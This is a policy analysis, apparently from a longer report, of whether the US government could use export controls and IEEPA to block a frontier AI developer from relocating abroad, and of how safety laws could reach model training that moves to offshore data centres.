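Movement across borders is also harder to see with AI. Customs officers recorded the batteries that went to Mexico, and anyone can look up a ship's flag, but a developer can send a finished model home over the internet. Governments would have less time to respond, too. The CFTC took almost three years to adopt a margin rule that didn't depend on guarantees, and in that time a developer could train several generations of models.

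## Could the US government stop a developer from leaving?

The US government could probably stop a frontier developer from moving its whole business abroad, because a president can block exports of chips and many payments to foreigners without asking Congress. But it has licensed, and sometimes encouraged, projects in which a company stays American and only trains its models abroad.

### Redwood Research's argument

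Redwood Research imagines a company that wants to escape the US government's influence altogether, perhaps because of political pressure or strict federal safety rules. The argument has five steps:

- To become independent, the company must take its chips, money, staff and intellectual property, including its model weights. Renting from an American cloud company would leave Washington in control.
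- The president can block these transfers with export controls and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law on foreign threats. Neither requires a vote in Congress.
- The company couldn't leave secretly. Smugglers often move chips a few thousand at a time, and a frontier developer would need to move millions. If it left its assets behind, it would fall behind its competitors.
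- The government would want to use its powers, because both parties treat leadership in AI as a matter of national security.
- The threat to relocate is therefore not credible, and companies can't use it to bargain over regulation.

Blocking a departure is also legally easier than taking over the company. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills without authority from Congress.

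The premise about chips in the United States is the strongest. Export controls apply even if the company still owns the chips. Shipments to Norway don't currently need a licence, but BIS could quickly require one. The table shows where the argument is weaker.

| What the company needs | Main US power | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips in the United States | Export licences | Few, once BIS requires a licence |
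| Chips already abroad | Limits on transfers and new supplies | The chips still work |
| Money | IEEPA | Needs a foreign interest in the property |
| Model weights | Export controls, possibly IEEPA | Easy to copy, and the law is unsettled |
| Staff | Few powers | People can resign and travel |

### Does IEEPA cover an American company's own property?

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), a tariff case, the U.S. Supreme Court set out the conditions for using IEEPA. The president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mainly from outside the United States, and can then block or prohibit dealings in "any property in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest".

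The second condition protects purely domestic transactions. If the Californian company in the worked example pays an American engineer from its San Francisco bank account, no foreigner has an obvious interest in the money. Frontier developers have foreign investors, but a shareholder doesn't normally own the company's property, as the Supreme Court explained in *Dole Food v. Patrickson* (2003).

Leaving, however, tends to create the foreign interest that IEEPA requires. A payment to an Emirati bank or a sale of weights to a foreign buyer involves a foreigner directly. If the company reorganised under a new parent in Abu Dhabi, the government could argue that the parent had an interest in everything the company owned. Courts have read "interest" broadly. In *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002), a federal appeals court let the government freeze the assets of a charity incorporated in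 Illinois because foreigners could benefit from them.

The company could also argue that the threat was domestic, because its own managers had decided to leave. The government would reply that the threat came from a foreign state gaining control of a frontier developer. Judges seldom question a president's declaration of an emergency, so the company would probably lose this argument. President Biden used IEEPA in 2023 to restrict American investment in Chinese chips and AI, though a ban on moving to an allied country would go much further.

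Weights are harder to cover because IEEPA doesn't let a president block exports of "information or informational materials". The exemption began with items such as books and films, and Congress broadened it in 1994 to cover any format. In 2020 two federal judges relied on it to temporarily block President Trump's restrictions on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. Model weights are information in the ordinary sense, but a court might decide they are more like a machine part than a film.

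Lawyers disagree about the similar question of whether the First Amendment protects model weights. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that it probably doesn't, because people don't use weights to express ideas. That argument would help the government only by analogy, since IEEPA exempts "information" and not just speech.

The exemption does not cover some exports that are already under export control. The amendment notes reproduced by CustomsMobile show that an earlier version also had an exception. But BIS repealed its general control on model weights in November 2026. The government would therefore have a stronger legal case if it first created a new control on the weights. With that control in place, it might not need IEEPA to block their export.

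IEEPA also exempts ordinary travel, so it gives the president little power over staff. Redwood Research accepts that people could leave with their own money, but doubts that what they remember would be enough to build a competitive company. This seems too confident, since former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and were competing with OpenAI within a few years. But they had American investors and cloud computing, and a group that left against the government's wishes might have neither.

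### What the tariff ruling changed

In February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that IEEPA doesn't let a president impose tariffs. The law lets the president "regulate" imports and exports, but the majority found no statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. They also said that reading "regulate" to include taxation would make IEEPA partly unconstitutional, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

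The ruling only slightly weakens Redwood Research's argument, which depends on blocking transactions rather than taxing them. The majority gave blocking imports and prohibiting transactions as examples of what IEEPA allows. It also described the law as a way of controlling "domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce", a description that would fit a departing developer quite well.

A developer could still cite the part of the opinion in which three of the six justices said that a president needs clear authority from Congress for a decision of great economic importance, even in an emergency. But IEEPA expressly mentions prohibiting transfers of property, so this objection would be weaker than it was against tariffs.

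If the president won in court, Congress would find it hard to intervene, because ending an IEEPA emergency against a president's wishes takes a veto-proof majority. According to the opinion, dozens of these emergencies are still in force, including one from the Iranian hostage crisis more than 40 years ago.

### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

The government has already used export law to restrict an American developer's models. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a specific company that it needs a licence for certain exports. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter covered any export, re-export or transfer of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, as well as access by any foreign person, including the company's foreign employees in the United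 States.

Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. A second letter on 26 June exempted certain partners and employees from the requirement for Mythos. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Anthropic restored international access to the more widely used model on 1 July, with tighter guardrails. The episode lasted 19 days.

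The legal basis for the June order was doubtful. Mayer Brown points out that the order went against BIS's own opinions on remote access, and that Congress hadn't yet passed the bill to extend export controls to remote access. Representative Michael McCaul said in 2024 that BIS lacked "clear legal authority" over exports of AI systems, according to WTTL's *AI Export Controls Act Clears House Committee*. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that an American legal-technology company with developers in Canada sued over the order.

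Moving weights to a foreign server looks much more like a traditional export than answering a foreign customer's question does, so the government would have a better case against a departing company than it had in June. The company would also have to obey or risk prosecution while the courts decided, and that delay could ruin the move.

The government would find it harder to stop a determined employee from stealing a model. At one byte per parameter, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single large hard drive. The government would have to rely on the threat of prison and the difficulty of using a stolen frontier model openly.

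### Chips already abroad and slow departures

Export controls are less effective against a company that already has chips abroad. If the chips stay in the same building with the same user, there may be nothing new to license, so the government would have to cut off further supplies to the company or the data centre's owner.

That would hurt the company's competitiveness quickly. Suppose the government cut it off with the 96,000 H100s from the worked example. In a nine-month run, they could perform 9 × 10^26 operations. If leading runs started at the size of the example and grew fivefold a year, they would reach this size after two years:

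3 × 10^26 × 25 = 7.5 × 10^27 operations

The company's largest run would be only 12% of that, so Redwood Research is probably right that the company would lose its competitive position. But its model would still use nine times the training compute at which the state safety laws begin to apply, so it could still be dangerous.

A slow move would also be harder to recognise. Suppose a company doubles its computing every year and puts 60% of the new capacity abroad. After three years, 53% of its computing would be outside the United States, even though it had moved no chips out of the country. Redwood Research expects even a gradual move to meet a backlash and cites the AI Diffusion Rule's limit on computing abroad, but that limit no longer exists.

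The company would eventually have to separate itself legally from the United States, which is difficult, but American companies have moved their legal homes before. Medtronic, which makes medical devices, became Irish in 2015 by buying a company there, and it kept its operational headquarters in Minnesota. In 2016, the drug company Pfizer abandoned a $160 billion merger that would have made it Irish, after the Treasury changed its tax rules. The government discouraged these moves mainly through tax law and did not treat them as emergencies.

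A frontier developer would get more attention than a maker of medical devices. If a foreign company tried to buy it, the president could block the sale on national security grounds, as President Trump did in 2018 when Broadcom, then based in Singapore, tried to buy the chip designer Qualcomm. But moving abroad only on paper, while keeping everyone in San Francisco, would be a poor way to escape safety rules because SB 53 would still apply.

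### Would Washington block a move to an ally?

The US government has much the same legal powers to stop a developer from moving to Britain or Canada as to the Emirates, but using them would do more political damage. Redwood Research points out that the United States has pressured allies before, for example to restrict chip exports to China and to follow its sanctions on Iran. In those cases it wanted help against a rival, whereas here it would be telling an ally not to accept a company that wanted to come.

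The June order at first made no exception for allies, which suggests that officials might do it anyway. But the order also gave allies a reason to want their own developers. Woodward and Rogoyski report the French president's warning that Europe couldn't build on models that might disappear overnight. They compare this with Europe's decision to spend billions on its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, because the United States could deny access to GPS. If Washington often uses its power over AI, more governments may help a developer leave.

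### Training abroad while staying American

None of this applies to the Californian company's plan to train a model in Abu Dhabi from January 2027. The company would stay American and bring the finished weights back to the United States. The US government has promoted Gulf projects like this one as a way to spread American technology, and has licensed chips for them.

An American company that trained its models abroad would remain within reach of US courts and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Training abroad could give the government some powers it wouldn't have if the company trained in Texas, because sending an existing model's weights to Abu Dhabi for further training may count as an export.

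President Trump has recently become more hostile to foreign data centres. In September 2026 he wrote that he was "not happy" with Google's plan to build in Finland, and he attributed the plan to the difficulty of getting American permits (ServerNews' *Дональд Трамп «не рад» плану Google развивать ИИ в Финляндии* (2026)). Finland's prime minister, Petteri Orpo, said he was not very worried and didn't expect Google to withdraw (Suopanki's *Pääministeri Orpo ei usko Googlen vetäytyvän Suomen-investoinneista Trumpin vuoksi* (2026)).

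On 20 November, Trump said at a news conference that he would not allow companies to build data centres in other countries. He then said that they could, but that they would face "a tremendous tax". He mentioned the Finnish project again but didn't say which companies would pay, how much or when (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). He said he hadn't yet told his own officials (Daly and Cooper, 2026, *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*). No order, bill or rule to impose the tax was publicly known by early December.

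It is also unclear how Trump could impose the tax. Bragg (2026), in *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas*, notes that the power to tax belongs to Congress. After the February ruling, the president can't use IEEPA to impose it. Other laws allow some import duties, but chips that go straight from Taiwan to Finland never enter the United States. Congress could tax American companies on their foreign data centres, although it couldn't tax the export of the chips. The president would have a better legal case for blocking a foreign project than for taxing it.

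Whether the tax affected offshore training would depend on what it covered. A tax on building data centres might not cover the Californian company, which would only rent chips from G42. It could cover sites that companies need abroad for reasons that have little to do with where they train models, such as giving customers fast service or complying with local data laws.

Even a fairly small tax could change some decisions. In the Carnegie model described earlier, an Emirati site is worth only 3.5% more than an American one if there is no war, so a 4% tax on the site's value would remove that advantage. That tax wouldn't deter a company that expected to wait a year longer for power at home, because the delay costs more than 5%. Faster permits might do more to keep such a company in the US. The Senate passed a bill to speed up energy projects the day before Trump spoke.

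### Can a company still use the threat to leave?

Redwood Research's conclusion is strongest when a company threatens to leave the United States because of a federal rule. The company could leave only if the president chose not to stop it with export controls or IEEPA, and a president who supported the rule would have good reason to use them. So Congress could reasonably treat the threat as a bluff.

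A president who opposed the safety rule might be less willing to use these powers to stop a developer from leaving. If Congress passed a safety law over the president's objections, for example, the president might cite the company's threat to leave as a reason to repeal it. Because the powers are discretionary, a company may only need to persuade one person not to use them.

IEEPA and export controls don't help a state keep a developer, because they don't apply to moves between states. California can't stop a company from moving to Texas. Redwood Research's argument also doesn't make it less plausible that a company would put its next training site in Norway, because it could do that without moving the company out of the United States.

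### National security powers are not safety rules

Keeping a developer in the United States preserves the government's ability to regulate it, but doesn't make anyone test its models. An official who wants America to stay ahead of China might block a company's departure and also oppose any rule that would slow its work. Trump said at the November news conference that the most advanced AI must remain in American hands (Rainey, 2026, *Trump Defends Data Centers*), a goal that doesn't require the AI to be safe.

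The June order came closest to a safety measure. Reports linked it to a way of bypassing the models' safeguards to make the models find and exploit software flaws, and Anthropic strengthened its guardrails before restoring access. But the order restricted only foreign users, so an American who knew how to bypass the safeguards could have kept using the models if Anthropic had been able to separate its customers by nationality. The government also published no safety criteria that other developers could follow.

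The government can also use national security powers against a developer that wants stricter limits on its technology. During a dispute over how the military could use Anthropic's models, the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. A federal judge in California found that this was retaliation for public criticism (Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*). In a separate case, a divided appeals court in Washington let the Pentagon exclude the models, and Anthropic asked the court to reconsider (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). A company that couldn't leave the country would have to fight such a decision in court or give in, even if it had refused the government's terms for safety reasons.

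## How can a rule be written so that moving the training does not avoid it?

Legislators can keep a safety rule in force when training moves abroad by tying it to the company that trains the model, or to the model's sale, instead of to the data centre. Several laws already do this. Enforcement is harder, because officials with full authority over the Californian company in the worked example still can't enter a data centre in Abu Dhabi.

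### Duties on the developer and its affiliates

The simplest design puts the duty on whoever trains the model, wherever that happens. California's SB 53 works this way but doesn't mention training abroad, so a developer could argue that the law doesn't apply outside the state. Adding a sentence that applies the duties wherever the training takes place would remove most of that doubt.

The main weakness is that companies can rearrange their ownership. An equal joint venture with an Abu Dhabi investor may have no controlling owner, and four subsidiaries could each do a quarter of a training run. A law can cover the split run by counting all the compute that went into a model, whoever supplied it, as the EU does. For joint ventures, it could hold any developer with a stake of at least 25% responsible. The threshold should apply only to owners that develop models, because otherwise a pension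 fund with a large stake would have to report on training it knows nothing about.

This design doesn't cover unrelated foreign companies outside the home state's jurisdiction. If the Californian company licensed a finished model from an independent Emirati developer, it might have no duties under the rule because it wouldn't have trained the model.

### Duties that begin with sale or release

A rule triggered by sale covers that licensed model too, because it applies to everyone who sells in the market. The EU's AI Act is the main example. It is weak on models that stay in-house or reach customers only through smaller models trained to imitate them.

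A legislature can make permission to sell a model depend on what its developer did during training. The European Commission already expects a developer to manage risks from the start of the main training run. A statute could go further and forbid the sale of a model unless its developer had kept test results and security records from that point. Any company that planned to sell would then have to comply during training, although officials might learn of a failure only months later.

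When a small model is trained to imitate a large one, a law could add the large model's training compute to the small one's. It should do so only when the same corporate group owns both models. Otherwise, a start-up that trained a model on a few thousand answers from another company's chatbot could be classed as a frontier developer.

### Reports on internal use

The rule needs to apply when a developer uses a model internally, even without a sale, because a model can cause harm before anyone buys it, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. California and Illinois require regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and the FRONTIER Act would too.

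The weakness of the state laws is that developers summarise their own assessments, so a company that assesses little has little to send. A better trigger would be an event that the company can't define for itself, such as passing 10^26 operations or the first day its staff use the model. The Californian company would pass 10^26 operations about 30 days into its run, and its staff would first use the model in April. The law should also count use by anyone who works for the developer or its affiliates in any country. Otherwise, the company could avoid the staff-use trigger by giving the model only to a team in Dubai.

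If the company never sells the model, this may be the only duty that ever applies under a law otherwise based on release. It is also the easiest to ignore, because there are no customers to notice a violation.

### Duties on cloud companies

A cloud company knows who rents its chips and for how long, so a government can ask it about large training runs without relying on developers. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposes adapting the identity checks banks use. Providers would identify any customer expected to exceed a compute threshold, and the customer's owners, and could set warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. Providers already count chip-hours for billing, so they wouldn't need to see the customer's data.

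The example run uses about 2.3 million chip-hours a day, so it would reach 50% of the American threshold after 15 days and 80% after 24. In practice, the provider would know much earlier, because renting 96,000 chips involves negotiating a contract.

The U.S. Department of Commerce proposed a rule of this kind in January 2024. Its *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) covered US persons who rent out computing, including from data centres they own abroad. They would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and report, within 15 days, any transaction that could let a foreign person train a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The report would have included the expected number of operations, the start and end dates, and how the customer protected its model weights. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to do the same or lose access to those services.

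The rule would not have covered the Californian company, because it was meant to stop foreign hackers and so exempted accounts whose customer and beneficial owners were all US persons. It would not have covered G42 either, since G42 isn't a US person and would be renting out its own chips. If an Emirati subsidiary of the Californian company had rented from Microsoft in Abu Dhabi instead, Microsoft would probably have had to report the run, because a company organised under Emirati law counts as foreign.

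The Commerce Department never finalised the rule. The administration would need a new legal basis for the training reports, because they relied on President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which is no longer in force. It could revive the identity checks fairly easily, because their legal basis was an order that President Trump signed in January 2021, and a presidential notice in the Federal Register (2026) still listed that order in March.

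Congress has focused on China. The Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access, passed the House 369 to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). It was still moving through Congress at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). A second bill would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse (IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026)). Neither bill would by itself require anyone to report an American developer's training run. California's vetoed SB 1047 came closer, because it would have required operators of large computing clusters to check any customer that bought enough computing to train a covered model.

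Customers can try to evade such checks. When American banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, some customers split their money into smaller amounts. A developer could divide its work among several cloud companies, and competition law may limit how much information those companies can share with each other. But a frontier run works best on one tightly connected cluster, so splitting it is expensive. Lax enforcement may be a bigger problem. *Oversight for Frontier AI* recounts that few banks complied with the reporting law for more than a decade, until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp increase in reports.

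Even good enforcement would leave two gaps. A provider can't easily tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, and a developer that owns its chips has no provider to report it. A law would have to require such a developer to report its own large clusters.

The chip rule of November 2026 offers a way to cover foreign operators such as G42, because it applies according to who the cloud customer is, wherever the data centre is. A similar safety rule could apply to customers of any nationality that use enough chips to pass 10^26 operations.

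### Agreements between governments

If the main host countries adopted similar rules, a developer would gain little by choosing one over another. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which he hopes to agree during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

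- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. There is no agreed text yet, and the announcement doesn't mention inspections abroad or countries accepting one another's audits. The compact might not cover the example run anyway, because only two of the five host countries compared earlier, Saudi Arabia and South Korea, belong to the G20.

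The politics are also difficult. In September every G20 member, including China and Russia, backed an American plan for light regulation, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) adds that the plan favours existing regulators over new ones and that members still disagree about safety. The United States had already rejected "centralised control" of AI by international bodies (Deccan Herald's *PM Modi goes against Donald Trump's stand*). Washington might accept common standards that each country enforces itself, but it would almost certainly reject an international inspectorate.

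Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain plans to seek an international agreement before passing its own AI law. Britain will therefore be asking other countries to accept standards that it hasn't yet put into law.

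Governments could start with a smaller group. The G7 founded the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to fight money laundering. It publishes 40 recommendations, which members put into their own laws, and lists countries that fall short. Banks then scrutinize customers from the worst offenders more closely. The task force placed the United Arab Emirates under increased monitoring in March 2022 and removed it in February 2024, after it tightened enforcement. A similar group for AI could threaten to restrict chip exports to a host country that refused to supervise training.

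Mutual recognition of audits would mainly save work. If Illinois and South Korea both required an audit of the Emirati site, each could accept the other's. Experience with medicines suggests that such agreements take a long time to arrange. The United States and the EU agreed in 1998 to recognise each other's inspections of drug factories, but had to renegotiate the deal in 2017, and the US regulator finished approving the EU countries' inspectorates only in 2019. AI auditing is much less mature than drug inspection. Developers might also choose whichever country had the most lenient auditors, so each government should keep the right to repeat a check.

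### Getting evidence from another country

Suppose California's attorney general suspects that the company broke its own security promises in Abu Dhabi in February 2027. Much of the evidence, including contracts, test results and managers' messages, would be in San Francisco. A court could also order the company to produce records it controls abroad. In *Aérospatiale* (1987), the US Supreme Court held that American courts don't have to try treaty procedures first.

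The remaining evidence would be harder to get, because international law doesn't let officials investigate in another country without its permission.

| Evidence | Who controls it | How to get it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test results, training logs | The developer | Court order in California |
| Door records, camera footage | G42 | Rental contract, or a request to an Emirati court |
| A look inside the building | G42 and the Emirati government | Rental contract and the host's consent |
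| Accounts from local technicians | The technicians | Voluntary interviews with the host's consent, or a request to an Emirati court |

Treaties would be a slow way to get evidence from abroad. The Hague Evidence Convention lets courts in member countries request evidence from one another for civil cases. Norway and South Korea are members, but the United Arab Emirates had not joined by 2025. Without a treaty, a court sends its request through diplomats, which can take a year or more, so the company might release its model before the court received an answer. Mutual legal assistance treaties mainly cover criminal investigations, but California's fines are civil.

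Contracts are more promising. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks' contracts with technology companies that support critical functions to let the banks' regulators inspect those companies. An AI law could similarly forbid large developers from training at any site whose owner hadn't agreed to admit inspectors, keep logs and make staff available for interviews. G42 would have a $400 million incentive to sign. The Emirati government could still refuse to let the inspectors in, but the developer would then have to train elsewhere.

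A dispute over audit inspections provides evidence that this kind of pressure can work. China long refused to let American inspectors examine the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress threatened to bar those companies' shares from American trading. The two countries reached an agreement in August 2022, and the inspectors then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong reading files and interviewing staff.

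Rewards can persuade witnesses to come forward even when no court could summon them. In 2014 the US Securities and Exchange Commission awarded more than $30 million to an informant living abroad. *Oversight for Frontier AI* suggests a similar scheme for employees of cloud companies, which could encourage a technician in Abu Dhabi to report a break-in.

### What could go wrong?

Rules that apply wherever a developer trains its models will overlap. Lancieri describes a trade-off between regulatory arbitrage and fragmentation (different rules in each country). At present, overlap mostly means extra paperwork. If five governments each imposed the $30 million annual cost assumed earlier for the state laws, the total would be 0.75% of revenue for a developer with annual sales of $20 billion. Accepting equivalent reports filed with other governments would reduce this cost. SB 53 already lets California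 accept an equivalent federal incident report, but not a foreign one.

Real conflicts between laws are rarer but more serious. A French law restricts the transfer of business documents for foreign court cases except through treaty channels, and in 2007 France's highest court upheld a €10,000 fine against a lawyer who had broken it. In *Aérospatiale*, the US Supreme Court held that the same French law didn't stop American courts from ordering companies to produce documents. A developer that trained at a French site could therefore face an American order to hand over records and a French ban on doing so, a conflict that only the two governments could fully resolve.

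Host states are likely to object more to duties on their own companies than to duties on an American tenant. The protests against the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited what whole countries could buy, support this. A law that requires the developer to collect the evidence should therefore meet less opposition than one that imposes duties on G42.

Strict rules could also help foreign competitors. When the Commerce Department first asked for comments on its cloud rule, some respondents warned that restrictions on foreign customers would drive those customers to providers headquartered elsewhere, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). *Oversight for Frontier AI* predicts something similar if the United States acts alone. These forecasts remain untested because the rule never took effect.

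Business can move to foreign competitors on a large scale, as it has in shipping, but the cost difference there is far larger than anything current AI rules add. A duty triggered by sale also treats foreign and domestic developers alike in the home market. It does not protect regulated developers in other countries, where competitors with no safety duties could undercut them, so this objection would become stronger if the rules became expensive.

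### The example developer under each design

The table shows how each design would apply to the Californian company's 2027 training run on chips rented from G42. Legislators can combine designs, for example by placing one duty on the developer and another on sale. Together these would cover the company throughout, and would still apply if the company sold a model that an unrelated company had trained.

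| Design | Training | Internal use | Sale | Main way to avoid it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duty on developer and affiliates | Covered | Covered | Covered | License an unrelated company's model |
| Duty triggered by sale | Checked afterwards | Checked afterwards | Covered | Keep the model in-house |
| Reports on internal use | Covered if compute is the trigger | Covered | Other duties needed | Conceal the use |
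| Cloud rule as proposed in 2024 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | None needed |
| Cloud rule for all large customers and operators | Covered | Covered if use is large enough | Covered if use is large enough | Own the chips |
| Agreement between governments | Covered if the Emirates join | Depends on the text | Depends on the text | Train in a country outside it |
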